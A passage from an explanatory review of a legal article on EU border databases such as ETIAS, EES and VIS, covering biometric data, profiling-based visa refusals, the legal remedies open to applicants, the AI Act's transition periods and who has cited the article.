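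Vavoula cites an article in which Javier Sánchez-Monedero and Lina Dencik dispute the project's premise that such movements reveal deceit. A nervous but honest traveller may make them too. In an early test by the developers, the software was right about three-quarters of the time, but the test involved only 32 people, some of whom were told to act out lies. Even if that result held at a real border, the software would wrongly flag about 250 of every 1,000 honest travellers as deceptive. NIST can at least test face recognition against a correct answer, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. In 2021 Dumbrava found no emotion-detection system in use at EU borders.

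### A stored face, without any error

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans the use of biometric data to identify people, with exemptions. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* gives the example of unlocking a phone with one's face, which is lawful if the owner consents freely and the company protects the data. The hotel worker has no such choice. Travellers who refuse to give biometrics to the EES cannot enter, so the EU relies on legislation instead of her consent.

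The GDPR's ban on processing biometric data covers a photograph only when software processes it in a way that can uniquely identify the person. A visa photograph that a consular officer looked at and filed can therefore become biometric data years later, when a system makes a facial template from it.

The law is strict about such data partly because people cannot change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. A camera can also capture a face from across a street, whereas taking fingerprints normally requires the person to stop and cooperate. Dumbrava adds that facial images may reveal ethnic origin, which increases the risk of unlawful profiling.

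Vavoula cites *Gaughran v United Kingdom* (2020), a European Court of Human Rights judgment that supports her concern about future uses. Police in Northern Ireland planned to keep a man's DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely after a drink-driving conviction. The Court held that keeping the photograph interfered with his private life, partly because the police might apply facial recognition to it. He did not have to show that they had done so or had mistaken him for someone else.

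The Court found a violation largely because the police could keep Gaughran's data indefinitely, regardless of how serious the offence was, and he had no real chance of a review. The three-year limit on EES files makes them easier to defend, but they cover people like the hotel worker, who took a holiday and, unlike Gaughran, committed no offence.

Vavoula asks in the subtitle of *Databases for Non-EU Nationals and the Right to Private Life* whether the EU is moving towards "generalised surveillance of movement". The EES entries for the hotel worker's arrival and departure reveal little about where she went during her fortnight. If police across the Schengen area could check faces in the street against the same images, each check could also record where she was and when.

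## From privacy to legal remedies, and who has cited the article

Vavoula argues that a privacy violation can lead to other violations once officials use the data they have stored. The EU collects and reuses a traveller's data, which affects her rights to private life and data protection under Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. If the data produce a hit and an official refuses her application because of it, she has to find out why and challenge the decision in court, as Article 47 of the Charter entitles her to do whatever her nationality. Karaiskou and Vavoula work out this last step in their article on remedies in the *Common Market Law Review* (2026, volume 63, issue 2).

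### From stored data to a refusal

In one of Karaiskou and Vavoula's examples, a breach of data protection directly causes an application to be refused. ETIAS fails to delete an old file when its retention period ends, a new application matches that file, and an official refuses the application because of the match. The match is accurate but unlawful, because the file should no longer exist.

Most refusals will probably not begin with a breach of privacy. Storing personal data interferes with private life, but the EU can justify this if the storage has a legal basis and is proportionate. The hotel worker from São Paulo could therefore lose her trip because of data the EU holds lawfully, and still get no usable explanation. That makes "gateway" slightly misleading, since the later violations don't depend on a privacy violation. But it helps the argument about remedies, because someone who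 thinks the databases are proportionate can still object to a refusal that nobody can contest.

A hit doesn't have to end in a refusal, since the national unit usually makes its own assessment. But the applicant may have to give more information about her life to show that she isn't a risk, which Karaiskou and Vavoula count as a further interference with her privacy. Gugliotta and Elbi, in *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, warn that caseworkers may come to question the output of ETIAS and the VIS less. The share of hits that end in refusal, counted separately for database hits and profiling hits, would show how strong the link between hits and refusals is, but ETIAS can't produce such figures until it starts.

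### The reasons an applicant receives

The official answer to Vavoula is that refused applicants receive reasons and may appeal, which is formally true. The ETIAS refusal notice must name the national unit responsible, give a ground from the fixed list, explain how to appeal and how to use data protection rights, and provide contact details for the data protection authorities. The unit must also state the facts and any additional reasoning in a free-text box.

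This form is better than the older one for visas, partly because of a court case. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), which concerned two visa refusals, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities must give the essence of their reasons, not just pick a ground from a list. An applicant can now learn from the ETIAS form that her passport matched an SIS alert for lost, stolen or invalidated documents, that an alert bars her from entry, or that a named member state objected. If the hotel worker had once reported her passport missing and later found it, she would know what to put right, so the official answer is fairly convincing for hits like this one.

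It is much less convincing for a profiling hit. She would read on the form that she poses an illegal immigration risk, but Karaiskou and Vavoula see no guarantee that the free-text box would include the reason. She also might not know that an algorithm was involved. The ETIAS Regulation lists at least 18 things that the authorities must tell the public about applications, and profiling is not one of them. A lawyer could learn from the Regulation that profiling was possible, but not whether it had affected her application.

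The screening rules will stay secret, because applicants who knew them could evade them. This is a reasonable concern for occupation and education, which applicants declare themselves. For example, a hotel worker who knew of a rule against hotel workers could claim to be an office clerk. But it is a poor reason to keep rules about age, sex and nationality secret, because officials can check those details against a passport.

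In its airline passenger judgment, *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court tried to reconcile secrecy with a fair hearing. The authorities need not disclose the criteria during the administrative procedure, but the person must understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. If the case goes to court, the person and the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, except where state security is at stake. Karaiskou and Vavoula read this as requiring an explanation of the particular hit and of the official's own reasoning. The Court did not go quite that far, but a general description of the software seems unlikely to help someone decide whether to sue.

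The security exception could remove much of this protection if national courts treated every ETIAS file as a security file. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that courts shouldn't do so, since the EU adopted ETIAS and the VIS under its powers over borders and visas. They would allow secrecy for profiles about terrorism, for example, but not for broader public-security concerns.

Visa applicants are worse off, because their refusal form has 17 boxes and at least four of them could conceal a profiling hit, including the one for "reasonable doubts" about whether the applicant intends to leave. The field for additional remarks appears to be optional. *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* was itself a visa case, so a consulate that left the field blank after a profiling hit could well be acting unlawfully, but the applicant would have to suspect a hit before they could challenge the omission.

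### Two ways to challenge a refusal

Data protection law gives the hotel worker one route. She can ask either the ETIAS Central Unit or the national unit for her data, and ask it to correct or erase anything wrong. The unit must reply within 30 days and explain any refusal in writing. If she is still dissatisfied, she can complain to a national data protection authority or, where Frontex handled the data, to the European Data Protection Supervisor. She can also go to court.

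Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the Central Unit's role, because no other EU migration database lets people take such requests directly to an EU body, but they fear that the unit will pass requests on to the member states in bulk. A bigger difficulty is that this route is designed for wrong or unlawfully held data. After a profiling hit there may be nothing to correct, because she really is 24, works in a hotel and lives in São Paulo.

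Her other option is to appeal against the refusal itself, in the state that made the decision and under that state's procedures. If the hit came from a French record, the French unit would normally decide, so she would have to appeal in France even though she was planning to visit Lisbon. She would have to do this from Brazil, perhaps without speaking French or having a lawyer who knew the system, and few people would do that for a two-week holiday. She could apply again instead, but the same traits would produce the same hit for as long as the screening rule remained in force.

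The record of the VIS suggests that few people will use these rights. Between September 2011 and December 2015, visa applicants made only a few dozen requests for access to their data, and even fewer for correction or deletion. The VIS was still being introduced in some places, and some applicants may have had no complaint. Lack of information is another likely reason. In a survey of about 570 visa applicants by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, only 11% said the application form had told them how the authorities would process their data.

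Organisations can bring some of these cases instead. *Climbing a Wall* (2024), an article on litigation against automated systems in migration and asylum, points out that the GDPR lets non-profit groups complain on behalf of the people whose data are at issue. When a campaign group challenged Britain's visa algorithm, the Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. No court ruled on that defence, and the EU could also use it for ETIAS refusals.

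Karaiskou and Vavoula propose changes that would leave profiling in place but make refusals easier to contest. After a database hit, the refusal notice should name the database and, where its rules allow, the state that entered the record. After a profiling hit, the notice should describe the logic of the algorithm, explain the hit in plain language without revealing the indicators, and set out the law and facts the official considered. Visa notices should say whether automated processing played a part. Karaiskou and Vavoula also want guidelines on which requests the Central Unit must handle itself.

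If an explanation leaves out the indicators, the applicant might learn little more than that similar travellers had overstayed. The official's own reasons would be more useful, because the applicant could answer them. If the official doubted that the applicant had a job to return to, she could send her employment contract.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, could eventually improve the notices too. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes stricter duties, such as risk management, human oversight and data-quality checks, on uses it classes as high-risk. In migration and border control, high-risk systems include those that assess the security, irregular-migration or health risk a person poses, tools that help to examine visa and asylum applications, lie detectors, and systems that detect or identify people.

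The legal scholar Evelien Brouwer explains in Verfassungsblog's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (2024) that people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. That would give the hotel worker much of what the ETIAS form lacks, if the screening rules count as AI.

The Act classifies biometric identification as high-risk, but not biometric verification. In *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Vavoula objects that verification can also discriminate. The distinction still makes some sense, because a false identification can do more harm to innocent people than a verification error can.

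The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the border uses and others on the same list, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. It did not change the separate transition for the large EU databases in Article 111(1), which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as it now stands. The deadline therefore depends on when an AI component enters service:

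| AI component enters service | Must comply with the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Apparently by 2 August 2030, under the general rule for public authorities |
| From 2 December 2027 | From the start |

The shared Biometric Matching Service, launched in 2025, has until the end of 2030. ETIAS could fall on either side of the line. If it started in July 2027 with AI in its screening process, applicants could wait almost three and a half years for the Act's full protection, whereas a start in 2028 should give it to them immediately. (The statistics repository might enter service before ETIAS does, in which case its AI tools could still benefit from the longer transition.)

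Vavoula calls the phased approach "understandable", since the EU is still building the links between the databases. Redesigning them halfway through could cause more delays and faults. The Act does require the EU to take its standards into account whenever it evaluates one of the databases. Brouwer, by contrast, counts the long transition among the Act's main failures. She also writes that the ban on live facial recognition for law enforcement will apply to the databases only by 2031. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 111 excludes the Act's bans from the transition, and most of them have applied since February 2025.

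Vavoula writes that the AI Act prohibits no AI system in migration, while Brouwer identifies four general bans that could matter there. One covers predicting whether a person will commit a crime, and Brouwer argues that it restricts the use of AI to refuse visas on security grounds. That ban would be less useful against a prediction that someone will overstay. Vavoula is right that lawmakers declined to ban the tools most specific to borders, especially lie detectors, which she thinks the Act should have prohibited because they are unreliable. EDRi makes the same complaint.

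Vavoula also expects providers to use an exception that lets them classify their own systems as low-risk, but the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it should not apply to ETIAS. Her objection to the Act leaving migration forecasts off the high-risk list is stronger, and the European Parliament wanted them included. A state can use such forecasts to prepare housing for new arrivals, but also to stop people from arriving.

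Vavoula also criticises an exemption from the rule that two competent people must normally confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national legislators can waive this rule for border control if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver has a practical justification at a crowded airport, where having a second officer check every match would lengthen the queues, but the case is much weaker when a match could lead to detention or deportation. The Act's only explanation for the exemption is the "specificities" of the fields it covers.

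Authorities will also register high-risk migration systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and they will not have to enter details of the training data or a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. Secrecy may stop people from evading a check, but the summary need not reveal any indicator. Vavoula is most worried about the statistics repository. Its data are anonymised and so fall outside data protection law, and the AI Act may not apply to it until the end of 2030. She warns of a "regulatory black site", which could describe how officials discover risky groups, but data protection law applies again as soon as they compare a named applicant with the resulting rules.

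### Who has cited the article

Vavoula's article had 20 citations, 12 of them in Web of Science, according to a page from the research database CrossMigration stored in May 2025. The total has probably grown since then. The same page gave a field citation ratio of 30, so the article had far more citations than the average work of its age and field, even though 20 is a modest number.

Many of these citations are minor. Forti's *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures* (2024) describes Europe's borders as AI-driven filters and criticises an "unshakeable confidence" in technology, much as Vavoula criticises techno-solutionism. Yet Forti cites her in an early footnote, alongside Brouwer, to support a background sentence about controls on foreigners after the end of internal border checks. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*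 (2025), in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, cites her in two long footnotes listing earlier work. It argues that human rights law needs a broader conception of rights to protect human dignity. *e-Securing the EU Borders*, on AI in European border management, includes her article in its references. The 2022 article by Derave and colleagues is closer to her subject because it also examines ETIAS.

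Vavoula herself has made the fullest use of the article. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite it on the pooling of data through interoperability, on discrimination, on the risks of machine learning in the databases, and for its forecast about facial recognition. They then discuss remedies in far more detail than the article does and conclude that profiling, under the current rules, "seems to be highly incompatible" with the right to an effective remedy. *Towards Autonomous Borders?* (Vavoula and Karaiskou, 2025) extends the inquiry to AI in migration management more generally. In a December 2025 afterword to a symposium on fairness, Vavoula called for sustained oversight and for research that starts from the experience of the people affected.

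Forti and the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* do not dispute the gateway argument in their footnotes, but citing an article does not amount to endorsing it. Brouwer comes closest to dissenting. She shares most of Vavoula's worries but wrote in 2024 that the planned ETIAS risk assessment did not yet involve AI. If she is right, the AI Act's right to an explanation would not help the hotel worker, who would have to rely on the Charter and the Court's case law.
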